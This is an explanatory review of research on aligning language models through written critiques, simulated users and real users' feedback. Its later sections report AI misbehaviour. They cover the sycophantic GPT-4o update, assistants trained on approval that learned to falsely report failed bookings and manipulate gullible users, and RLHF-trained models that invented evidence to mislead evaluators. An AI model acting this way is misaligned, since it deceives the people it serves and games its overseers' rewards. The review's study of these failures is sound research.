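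### Keeping or discarding an expert's words

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used the same expert throughout and varied how much of the expert's judgement they kept. In their first task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. For each story, it wrote a detailed critique, discussed what score to give and then chose a number from 0 to 100.

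The reward model was another copy of Qwen3-8B. The policy practised against it for a few hundred steps, the expert assessed a new batch of stories, and the researchers updated the reward model before the next round. They compared three versions:

- with scores only, the reward model learned to predict the expert's number
- with full assessments, it learned to write the critique, the discussion and the score
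- with comments only, it graded stories with the critique in view, then learned to produce the same gradings without it.

The researchers estimated the largest attainable gain by training the policy directly on the expert's scores for roughly 100,000 stories, which raised its average score by 39 points. The table shows how much of that gain each version recovered.

| The reward model learned from | Stories assessed at the start | Stories assessed in each later round | Share of attainable gain |
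|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessments | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Full assessments | 9,000 | 4,500 | About 80% |
| Full assessments | 3,000 | 1,500 | About 80% |
| Comments only | 3,000 | 1,500 | About 80% |
| Scores only | 20,000 | 10,000 | Over-optimised within 200 steps in every round |

Training on full assessments recovered 80 to 100% of the attainable gain with 3 to 20 times fewer expert samples than direct training. Comments alone worked as well as full assessments with the same amount of data. The policy exploited errors in the scores-only reward model much sooner than errors in the comments-only model, even though the scores-only model started with nearly seven times as many assessed stories.

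A likely reason is that a score can have many explanations. The expert's instructions were to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings. If a story ends with a sermon and gets 55, a reward model given only the number could attribute the score to the ending, the length or the characters' names. A critique that identifies the ending as the problem removes much of this ambiguity.

The scores-only model also produced its number immediately, while the others wrote out an assessment first. Some of their robustness may therefore come from reasoning before grading rather than from the content of the expert's comments.

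In the second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It then had to plan the best first experiment that one researcher could finish in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. Training directly on its scores raised the average by 18 points, and training on full assessments produced the same gain with a tenth as many expert samples. The researchers didn't test a scores-only reward model on this task.

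They also tried cheaper methods that left the reward model's parameters unchanged, and one that only revised the policy's prompt.

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Revising the policy's prompt from comments | 0% | 25% |
| Untrained reward model with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Reward model with a written marking guide based on expert assessments | Up to 35% | About 35% |

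The marking guide needed 30 to 50 times fewer expert samples than direct training, but for research plans it did no better than the expert's original instructions. Comments helped most when the researchers fine-tuned on thousands of them. Fine-tuning on only a small number initially reduced the story reward model's agreement with the expert. This method would be better suited to a company that employs expert graders than to one person who wants to teach her own chatbot.

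Because the expert's scores also set the maximum, the experiment shows that comments can reduce the number of samples needed, but not that they can achieve more than abundant scores. The researchers stopped the direct training by hand when the outputs became too repetitive, and a different stopping point would have changed the percentages. They ran each method only once or twice.

The expert was a model, and it wrote each critique just before choosing the score. People may explain their scores less completely, and writing critiques would take them longer than giving scores. One estimate suggests that a comment takes three times as long as a preference. If the same ratio holds for scores, a 20-fold reduction in samples would still save a lot of time, but a threefold reduction would save none. A detailed critique of a whole story would probably take more than three times as long as a score.

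### Learning from errors in code and mathematics

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) mostly used feedback that required no human work. They illustrate the method with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's answer includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the model reassesses its answer with this comment in its context, it lowers the probability of the part that extends the list to n and changes little else.

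In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on 131 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench test. When a program failed, the model received the error message or the failed test. If another of its attempts at the same problem had succeeded, it received that solution instead. The baseline was GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question and applies the difference equally to every token in the answer.

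Self-distillation reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO 41.2%. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many attempts. On science questions and software tool use, where the model had no written feedback and learned only from its own correct attempts, self-distillation averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

Error messages alone contributed less than these results suggest. In a shorter programming experiment, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages, 42.6% with the model's own correct solutions and 48.3% with both. The method also depends on the model's ability to use feedback, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with this method than with GRPO.

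A later test cast doubt on the programming result. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* that the original experiment trained and evaluated the model on the same problems, holding back only some of the checks on each program. They repeated the experiment, using half the problems for training and half for testing. After 200 steps, self-distillation had lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on new problems by 2.5 percentage points, while GRPO had raised it by 3.7. Two other models showed the same pattern.

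Self-distillation on one subject could also lower accuracy in others. When Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry, its average accuracy in the other four areas fell by 16.6 points with self-distillation and rose by 1.6 with GRPO. The result was similar after training on biology, physics or materials science, though not after training on tool use.

A model given a solution has little need to hesitate or explore alternatives, so training it on the predictions it makes then may teach it to stop doing so. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) found that feedback on each token can damage the search for answers in models that reason at length. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, reports that complete solutions do harm, but critiques that keep the correct steps and rewrite only the wrong ones help.

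Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used written critiques to train Llama 3.1 8B on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing. Llama answered a question, a much larger Qwen model criticised the answer, and Llama tried again. One training method taught Llama to give the second answer at the first attempt, weighting that answer according to how far its reward exceeded the average for first attempts. The other method added the task of predicting the critique.

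All results in the table are for a single attempt without a critique. "Text revision" refers to Feedback Descent, which improves text directly and leaves the model unchanged.

| Training | Logic puzzles | Mathematics | Stories, out of 10 | Varied writing, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 37.6% | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| GRPO, one attempt | 37.3% | 52.6% | 6.83 | 5.92 |
| GRPO, two attempts with a critique | 35.2% | 52.3% | 6.41 | 6.29 |
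| Text revision | 5.5% | 41.5% | 8.25 | 5.30 |
| Learning from second answers | 80.2% | 54.8% | 8.80 | 6.71 |
| Predicting critiques | 88.0% | 56.7% | 8.40 | 6.39 |

Ordinary GRPO with critiques did little better than GRPO without them, because the model learned to use a critique but not to answer well without one. The content of the critiques also mattered, since learning from second answers worked less well on the puzzles and mathematics when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a statement of only whether the answer was correct. However, the critic was nearly 30 times larger than the learner, so its critiques may have passed on some of its skill.

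Even strong results in code and mathematics would be weak evidence about human preferences. An error message helps a model reach a goal that nobody disputes, such as a program that runs. The comment on the house-sitter's note also has to convey part of the goal, because no test can determine how informal the owner wants the note to be. Error messages are also reliable, take little effort to produce and often identify the line that failed. People can be vague, miss the real problem or change their minds, so a model that learns well from error messages may still learn poorly from people's comments.

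### When people write the comments

The first trial of rewriting and imitation, in 2022, used 100 comments that the researchers wrote about a model's summaries of Reddit posts. The model wrote 20 new versions of each summary, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the version closest in meaning to the comment. Evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time. They preferred summaries from GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries 44% of the time, but with only 100 test posts, this difference could be due to chance.

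Only the largest models of the time could use comments reliably enough for this method. In a separate test, Scheurer and colleagues told models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest version did so 8.7% of the time.

A larger experiment, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), had the same annotators give several kinds of feedback. For each of 5,000 training posts, an annotator chose between two summaries, commented on a third and wrote an ideal summary. Imitating rewrites based on the comments worked at least as well as imitating the ideal summaries, whatever the amount of data.

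Combining comments and comparisons worked best. A model trained on the rewrites produced 64 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on comparisons picked one. Evaluators preferred the picked summaries to the human-written ones about 50.8% of the time, more often than with either kind of feedback alone. Collecting the data and running the human evaluations cost $40,000.

The larger study also weakened the earlier result. With 100 comments, imitating the rewrites was no better than imitating the original summaries, and each won 19.6% of comparisons with the new human summaries. Choosing the rewrite closest in meaning to the comment worked no better than choosing at random. Scheurer and colleagues think this is because the comments came from many annotators and were more varied than those the researchers had written.

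Developers can also use people's comments to train reward models that write a critique before choosing between two answers. Training usually rewards only the correct choice, which a model can make half the time by guessing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20 to 30% of correct choices, even by strong models, came with flawed critiques. They added a reward for critiques that made the same main points as a person's.

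This raised a 7-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on seven tests from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but the seven results it lists average 63.4%.) Wang and colleagues then used the reward model to train a policy. Four language models compared its answers with those of a policy trained with a choices-only reward model. On average, they rated the first policy's answers better in 52% of comparisons and the second's better in 39%, with the rest tied.

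Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tested this method on two other models and found almost no gain over training on choices alone. Their own method turns a person's comment into a checklist of points that a good critique should cover. A critique that gets m points right, leaves out u and gets e wrong earns a bonus proportional to

2m / (2m + u + 2e),

provided its final choice is correct. With two points right, one missing and one wrong, this is 4/7, or about 0.57. A second model learns to write such checklists for pairs of answers that have no comment.

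With 12,000 human comments and 48,000 pairs that had only choices, the method raised average accuracy from 65.9% to 69.2% for one model and from 67.4% to 70.3% for the other. The versions trained only on choices also wrote critiques first, so reasoning before a verdict can't explain the difference, though it might in Ye and Benton's experiment. Accuracy kept improving when Li and colleagues added comments without changing the number of pairs. But some of the gain may come from the outside language model that turned the human comments into the checklists used for training.

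Training can also use people's comments as written. For *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people compared actions by AI agents, such as messages that might reveal private details, and explained their choices. When an agent practised on the same tasks, a language model read those explanations before scoring the agent's new attempts. Small agents trained this way followed people's privacy norms better, and the method could work better than a reward model trained on the same explanations. However, the method needs human comments on every training task, and participants judged invented situations. Two people agreed on the better action about 78% of the time, so the agents learned widely shared norms more than any one person's preferences.

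## Language-model assistants trained with simulated users

A person who comments on a chatbot's draft is responding to a guess about what she wants. The chatbot could ask her before writing, but learning what to ask takes thousands of practice conversations, and few people would take part in that many. Developers therefore often use a second language model to play the user.

Training an assistant with a simulated user carries the roles of the fruit and building games over to conversation. The simulated user is the principal and has a hidden goal, such as buying a particular toy. The assistant sees only the dialogue. At the end, a program or language model with access to the goal then scores how well the assistant found or met it. This setup is close to an assistance game in which the designer has fixed the principal's policy. As in the fruit and building games, the training reward is a single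 number that no person supplies.

### Buying a toy from a vague request

Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, turned existing test tasks into conversations of this kind. They started with a full specification, such as an order for a toy excavator for children over three, and had a language model rewrite it as opening requests at three levels of detail. The vaguest was "I need something to keep him busy", and the most concrete mentioned a little kid who loves big construction vehicles.

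The simulated user has two parts. One plays the shopper, who answers briefly and only from what she currently has in mind. The other knows the right product and updates what the shopper has in mind after each exchange, using only details that the conversation has plausibly brought up. For example, if the assistant asks whether the boy likes vehicles, the shopper might start to think of a digger.

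After each turn, the assistant ranks 15 products in a separate thread. One is the right product, and the others are the top Amazon results for a similar search. The main measure is how often the right product is in first place when the assistant decides to stop, which would happen 6.7% of the time by chance. A combined score also rewards near misses and speed:

score = 1.5 × (1 − (rank − 1)/14) − 0.02 × turns.

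An assistant that ranks the right product third after six turns scores about 1.17. Dai and colleagues built similar tests from office work and programming tasks, and had a language model write the 14 alternatives. The table shows how often, on average, 14 language models identified the right task.

| Task | Vague request | Moderately vague request | Concrete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 22.0% | 24.3% | 27.9% |
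| Office work | 27.6% | 38.7% | 88.0% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 41.5% | 78.1% |

All 14 models did well on the shopping test when they had the customer's preferences, so the hard part was finding those out. Some models spent few turns on this. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 usually stopped after one or two, whereas Alibaba's Qwen models took six to nine. Concrete requests helped much less in shopping than in the other tasks, probably because the 15 products were so similar.

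### People in the assistant's role

Fifty people then took the assistant's place in the shopping test, with five products and only concrete requests. They put the right product first 48% of the time. For the same products and requests, the models' median was about 25% and the best model reached 36.9%. With so few conversations, the difference between people and the best model could be due to chance.

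People did worse than all 14 models on the combined score, averaging 0.64 compared with 0.70 to 1.10 for the models. When people missed the right product, they seem to have ranked it very low, perhaps because they paid little attention to the rest of the list.

People found the right product more often than the models partly because they were better at drawing out information. When Dai and colleagues gave the models transcripts of the people's conversations and asked them to guess the product, the models' median accuracy rose to 49.5%, about the same as the people's own.

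### Demonstrations and reward for the same role

Dai and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for the shopping role in two ways. One version learned by SFT from 500 example conversations. The other started from the same untrained model and was trained by reinforcement learning in conversations with the simulated user, with a reward based mainly on the right product's final rank. The table shows the results for about 300 new vague requests. A wrong answer counts as confident if the model's uncertainty was below the median.

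| Training | Right product first | Combined score | Confident but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 0.24 | 53.0% |
| SFT | 19.6% | 0.61 | 30.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 23.6% | 0.62 | 18.8% |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved on the untrained model. Its four-percentage-point lead over SFT was within the margin of error, and the combined scores were almost equal. By the formula, these scores mean an average rank of about 11th before training and about 8th after either kind of training. A random order would also average 8th.

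This is a rare direct comparison of demonstrations and reward in a role-based task, but the demonstrations did not come from people. Each was the best of five sampled conversations, so some measure of success had already shaped the SFT data. People were nearly twice as accurate as the models, so their conversations might have made better demonstrations, but Dai and colleagues did not train on them. In the setting people had faced, with five products and concrete requests, the model scored 26.6% before training, 22.5% after SFT and 27.5% after reinforcement learning, so neither method clearly improved it.

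### A simulator that learned from real users

An assistant that practises with one simulated user may learn to suit that user's habits, much as the fruit-collecting pairs developed private codes. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user.

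All the simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and received a hidden intention, such as getting a text rewritten concisely. The basic role-player was only prompted to act like a human user. The fine-tuned simulator had also learned through SFT to reproduce what real users typed in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. The human demonstrations therefore showed how to act as a user, not as an assistant. After each conversation of up to five exchanges, two language models given the hidden intention scored the assistant's replies.

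The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a creative piece with two anonymous assistants. At each turn, participants saw both replies and continued from the one they preferred.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against initial assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
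| Trained with role-player, against initial assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

Training with the role-player made no detectable difference to people, although it raised the assistant's score in conversations with the role-player from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The same assistant scored only 72.9 in conversations with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. Testing an assistant with a simulator it was not trained with can therefore reveal some weaknesses before a more expensive trial with people.

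Better role-players may still be useful. On WildBench, a test based on real users' requests and graded by language models, the assistant trained with the basic role-player had a win rate of 55.4% against the initial assistant. Giving the role-player varied personalities raised this to 61.3%, and using the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 68.4%. A larger role-player model brought no clear gain, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised its assistant's win rate from 67.9% to 75.0%.

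The trial with people included only the basic role-player, so it doesn't show whether better role-players would have failed too. It also covered only writing, and on WildBench the choice of simulator made no significant difference in mathematics or programming. But the result fits *AssistanceZero*, where recordings of real players also produced better training partners than reward alone.

### Learning which questions to ask

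A prompted simulator can be enough when it only has to answer questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask people about images they wanted. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and turned the rest into a request. The simulated user had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description, and the reward was the share of the removed details that this description included.

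A request for a picture of a family at breakfast, for example, might leave out the food and the type of table. The assistant gets no reward for repeating what the request already contains, so it has to learn what people tend to leave out. When it could ask one question for each missing detail, training raised the share of missing details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the untrained assistant recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so the gain came from asking questions rather than better guessing.

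In a trial with 76 people, each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they wanted. The researchers compared both the original request and the assistant's final description with a full description of the photograph, and measured how much the similarity in meaning increased. It rose by 0.035 with the trained assistant and 0.018 with the untrained one. With the trained assistant, people also answered fewer questions, 2.8 per image instead of 4.9, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. But the questions and answers were longer, so each conversation contained more words.

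With people, the trained assistant led by 0.01 to 0.03 across several measures of similarity between texts and images, compared with 0.04 to 0.20 with simulated users. The lead may have been smaller partly because people wrote fairly detailed requests, typically 74 words long, which left the assistant less to work out about what they wanted. The trial did not measure whether people liked the images.

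This task suited a prompted simulator better than the writing task did. The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they had a fixed goal and could answer factual questions about it, as the simulator could. Someone writing a personal statement may change her mind when she sees a draft, and a role-player that always cooperates gives the assistant little practice in handling such changes. The reward also counted specific details, whereas Suh and colleagues relied on language models' judgments of whole conversations.

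*CollabLLM* (2025) reported gains in writing from training an assistant with simulated users. A simulator continues the conversation several times from each of the assistant's replies, and the average score of those continuations becomes the reply's reward. A question that delays the draft can therefore receive a higher reward than an immediate answer. In a trial with 201 people, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%.

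The trial of Microsoft's *CollabLLM* had two baselines, according to an article about the project. One was trained on rewards for single replies, and the other was prompted to ask clarifying questions. The CollabLLM assistant beat both, so its advantage involved more than an instruction to ask questions. Suh and colleagues class its simulator as a prompted role-player, which suggests that their own null result does not apply to every use of such simulators. Neither baseline had learned from demonstrations of good collaboration, so the trial provides little evidence about whether reward works better than demonstrations.

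### An assistant that leaves decisions to the person

Questions can also annoy users, especially programmers in the middle of a line. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to complete only the predictable parts of a program and leave the rest to the user. This is meant to increase the user's empowerment, or influence over what happens next. Typing routine code gives the user little influence because the code is already predictable.

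The training data are finished programs, cut off at random points. A language model estimates the probability of the text that follows each cut, and the assistant learns by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to write the longest continuation whose joint probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90% and 60%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to write the first three, which have a joint probability of 85%, and to stop before the fourth, which would lower it to 51%.

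This method learns from demonstrations, without ratings or an inferred goal. In the experiment, Google's Gemma model, rather than people, wrote the programs used as demonstrations. Gemma also played the programmer in the simulated tests, where the method increased the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over ordinary SFT.

Eighteen people then tried the assistant on a programming problem, and 14 (78%) said they preferred it to the alternative. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the alternative's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333.

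The trial compared the trained assistant with an untrained model limited to 20-token suggestions, not with the SFT version from the simulated tests. It therefore shows that people preferred the trained assistant to a basic one, but not that choosing where to stop works better than ordinary SFT. The best settings may also differ between simulated and real programmers. The main simulated results used a threshold of 80%, but people in a pilot study tended to prefer one of about 6%, which allows longer suggestions.

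### How well simulated success predicts success with people

A gain with simulated users is a reason to run a trial with people, but it is weak evidence of the result. With people, the image assistant kept part of its advantage, and the writing assistant trained with the basic role-player kept none.

Some simulators reproduce average results well. Dai and colleagues checked theirs with people who were looking for something they had already bought. Three assistants identified the right product 40.9% of the time with these people and 42.0% with simulated shoppers. But because the people already knew what they wanted, the check can't show whether the simulator behaves like someone with only a vague idea, the condition in which the models performed worst.

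Simulated users made customer service tasks too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks that normally use a simulated customer. The same assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers tended to give all the information needed at once and rarely complained when something went wrong. Of people's messages, 29% were short, compared with 1% of those from customers simulated by GPT-4o. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), by contrast, simulated users spoke much more often than people did, and 23.8% of their remarks announced what they would do next, compared with 1.3% of people's.

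These habits may come partly from training models to be good assistants. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that models without that training capture the variety of human language better. Fine-tuning on real users' messages does not fully solve the problem. The four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested, including one trained on WildChat, resembled people less than the best prompted models did. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' limited ability to follow detailed role-playing instructions. A simulator that works well for practising open-ended writing can therefore work poorly for practising tasks such as changing a flight booking.

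The final score can be as unrealistic as the simulated user. The customer-service tests give a reward of 1 if the final database matches the expected result exactly, and 0 otherwise. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Using the simulator's ratings instead doesn't solve this problem, because simulated customers rated the quality of the conversation more generously than people did.

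*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used logs of real conversations between people and language models to train simulators that estimate both what a user would type next and how satisfied she is. The simulators' satisfaction ratings matched people's own ratings more closely than prompted simulators' ratings did. The researchers then used the trained simulators' ratings as the reward for training assistants.

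## Deployed assistants: ratings, approval and conversation logs

Developers of deployed assistants can use feedback from real users instead of simulated ones. Some users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and others respond to a disappointing answer by typing what they wanted. Both kinds of feedback can improve an assistant. But when training rewards approval, the assistant may learn to win approval without giving better answers.

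### How OpenAI combines its signals

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that rate each answer on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

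OpenAI says the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, but it did not publish the weights. It also did not identify its "primary reward signal" or explain how it converts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into rewards. OpenAI compares answers side by side when it tests new versions, but it did not say whether it also uses these comparisons to calculate rewards in training.

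### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

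In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Later that week, it explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

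To see how a new reward can have this effect, suppose a user asks whether to quit her job tomorrow and sell handmade mugs. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user approval, while an enthusiastic answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. With approval weighted at 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58, but at 50% the enthusiastic answer does, 0.70 to 0.60.

OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different people, and they seemed to like it. This test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it had the same weakness as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from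 users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Two days after the release, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and to offer some new versions to volunteers first. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, so it was still using feedback from users, but in a different way.

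The incident shows that a model can get worse in ways that standard tests and user approval don't reveal. The testers' vague remarks were a better warning than the approval figures. The incident can't show how much the thumbs data contributed, because several things changed at once and OpenAI did not report results for a version without that reward. It is also weak evidence against scalar rewards in general, since the signal that had limited sycophancy was itself a reward.

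*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a cleaner test of how much weight to give approval. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would leave a "Love" reaction, then randomly assigned real users to one of three versions of an assistant. Giving this reward a moderate weight increased Love reactions by 9.7%, and a heavy weight increased them by 28%. But the heavily weighted version also started ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because warm goodbyes attract Love reactions.

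Comparisons can contain the same bias as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model trains on user approval alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. Each round of training made highly rated behaviour more likely and poorly rated behaviour less likely.

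| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To report success falsely or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
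| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the therapy-style conversations, the researchers then limited the harmful ratings to a small group of users. Even when this group was only 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could recognise them from background details, such as signs of gullibility, although the effect didn't depend on that particular clue. Because the reward is highest when each user gets what she approves of, training that personalises an assistant can also teach it which users to manipulate.

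Countermeasures had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the assistant then learned to talk people out of their trips instead of lying about their tickets. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

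The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers, so the experiment can't measure how many real users would. It does show that a developer can't rely on a large majority of sensible users to prevent the problem.

### Evaluators who approve more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another wrote programs. Both learned first from demonstrations and then from a reward.

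For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programs, they based the reward on passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people rely on a few simple tests.

Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. The table shows how their judgements changed after the model's reward training.

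| Training reward | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. After training, the passage model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

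However, the results for the passages may be weak evidence about normal RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the text. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. When the researchers supplied the full text, used a newer model and let it reason step by step, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

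In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say they withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model to represent people who don't have time to check a long article. That situation is realistic, but the result then shows only that training can favour persuasion when the judge has no way to check the facts. The programming result looks more reliable. The software truncated about a third of the problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

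Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. This improved accuracy, and the models' remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Correctness was still a scalar reward, so the main problem with the other rewards was what they measured, not that they were scalar.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar gap between approval and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, 48% more than before. But in a simulated marketplace, the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

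### Would richer feedback avoid the problem?

Demonstrations avoid part of this problem. A person who writes an ideal answer isn't judging the model's work, so training a model only to copy her doesn't reward it for persuading her. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the models trained only on demonstrations were wrong about as often as the reward-trained versions, but people caught more of their mistakes.

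A model that copies demonstrations still learns the demonstrator's errors, and a demonstrator who enjoys flattery may write flattering answers. If a developer turns the demonstrations into a reward, as in adversarial imitation, the model can again earn reward by fooling a judge, although the judge is a classifier rather than a person.

Even in written feedback, people can't report a problem they haven't noticed. A user who wrongly believes that the assistant has booked her flight will type "thanks" as readily as she will press thumbs-up. Her words could still be more useful than the button, because "Thanks for booking my flight" reveals her mistake to anyone who can see that the booking failed. None of these experiments tested this, and Wen and colleagues leave open whether more detailed feedback would be harder to exploit.

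### Learning from the user's next message

People often correct chatbots without being asked. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat. In about 27% of messages, users tried a request again and included some feedback, while only 1% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth exchange, 83% of messages were new attempts with feedback.

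*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports mixed results from training models towards answers that users had praised and away from those they had criticised. This may be because some users praised a chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused.

The researchers then tried to use the content of the complaints. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to users' requests, either from scratch or by revising the original answer in response to the complaint. The researchers trained two smaller models on these answers with SFT. The table shows the models' scores on MT-Bench and WildBench after training on answers to WildChat requests. MT-Bench is a set of short questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests.

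| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| From scratch, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| From scratch, requests followed by complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Revised using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

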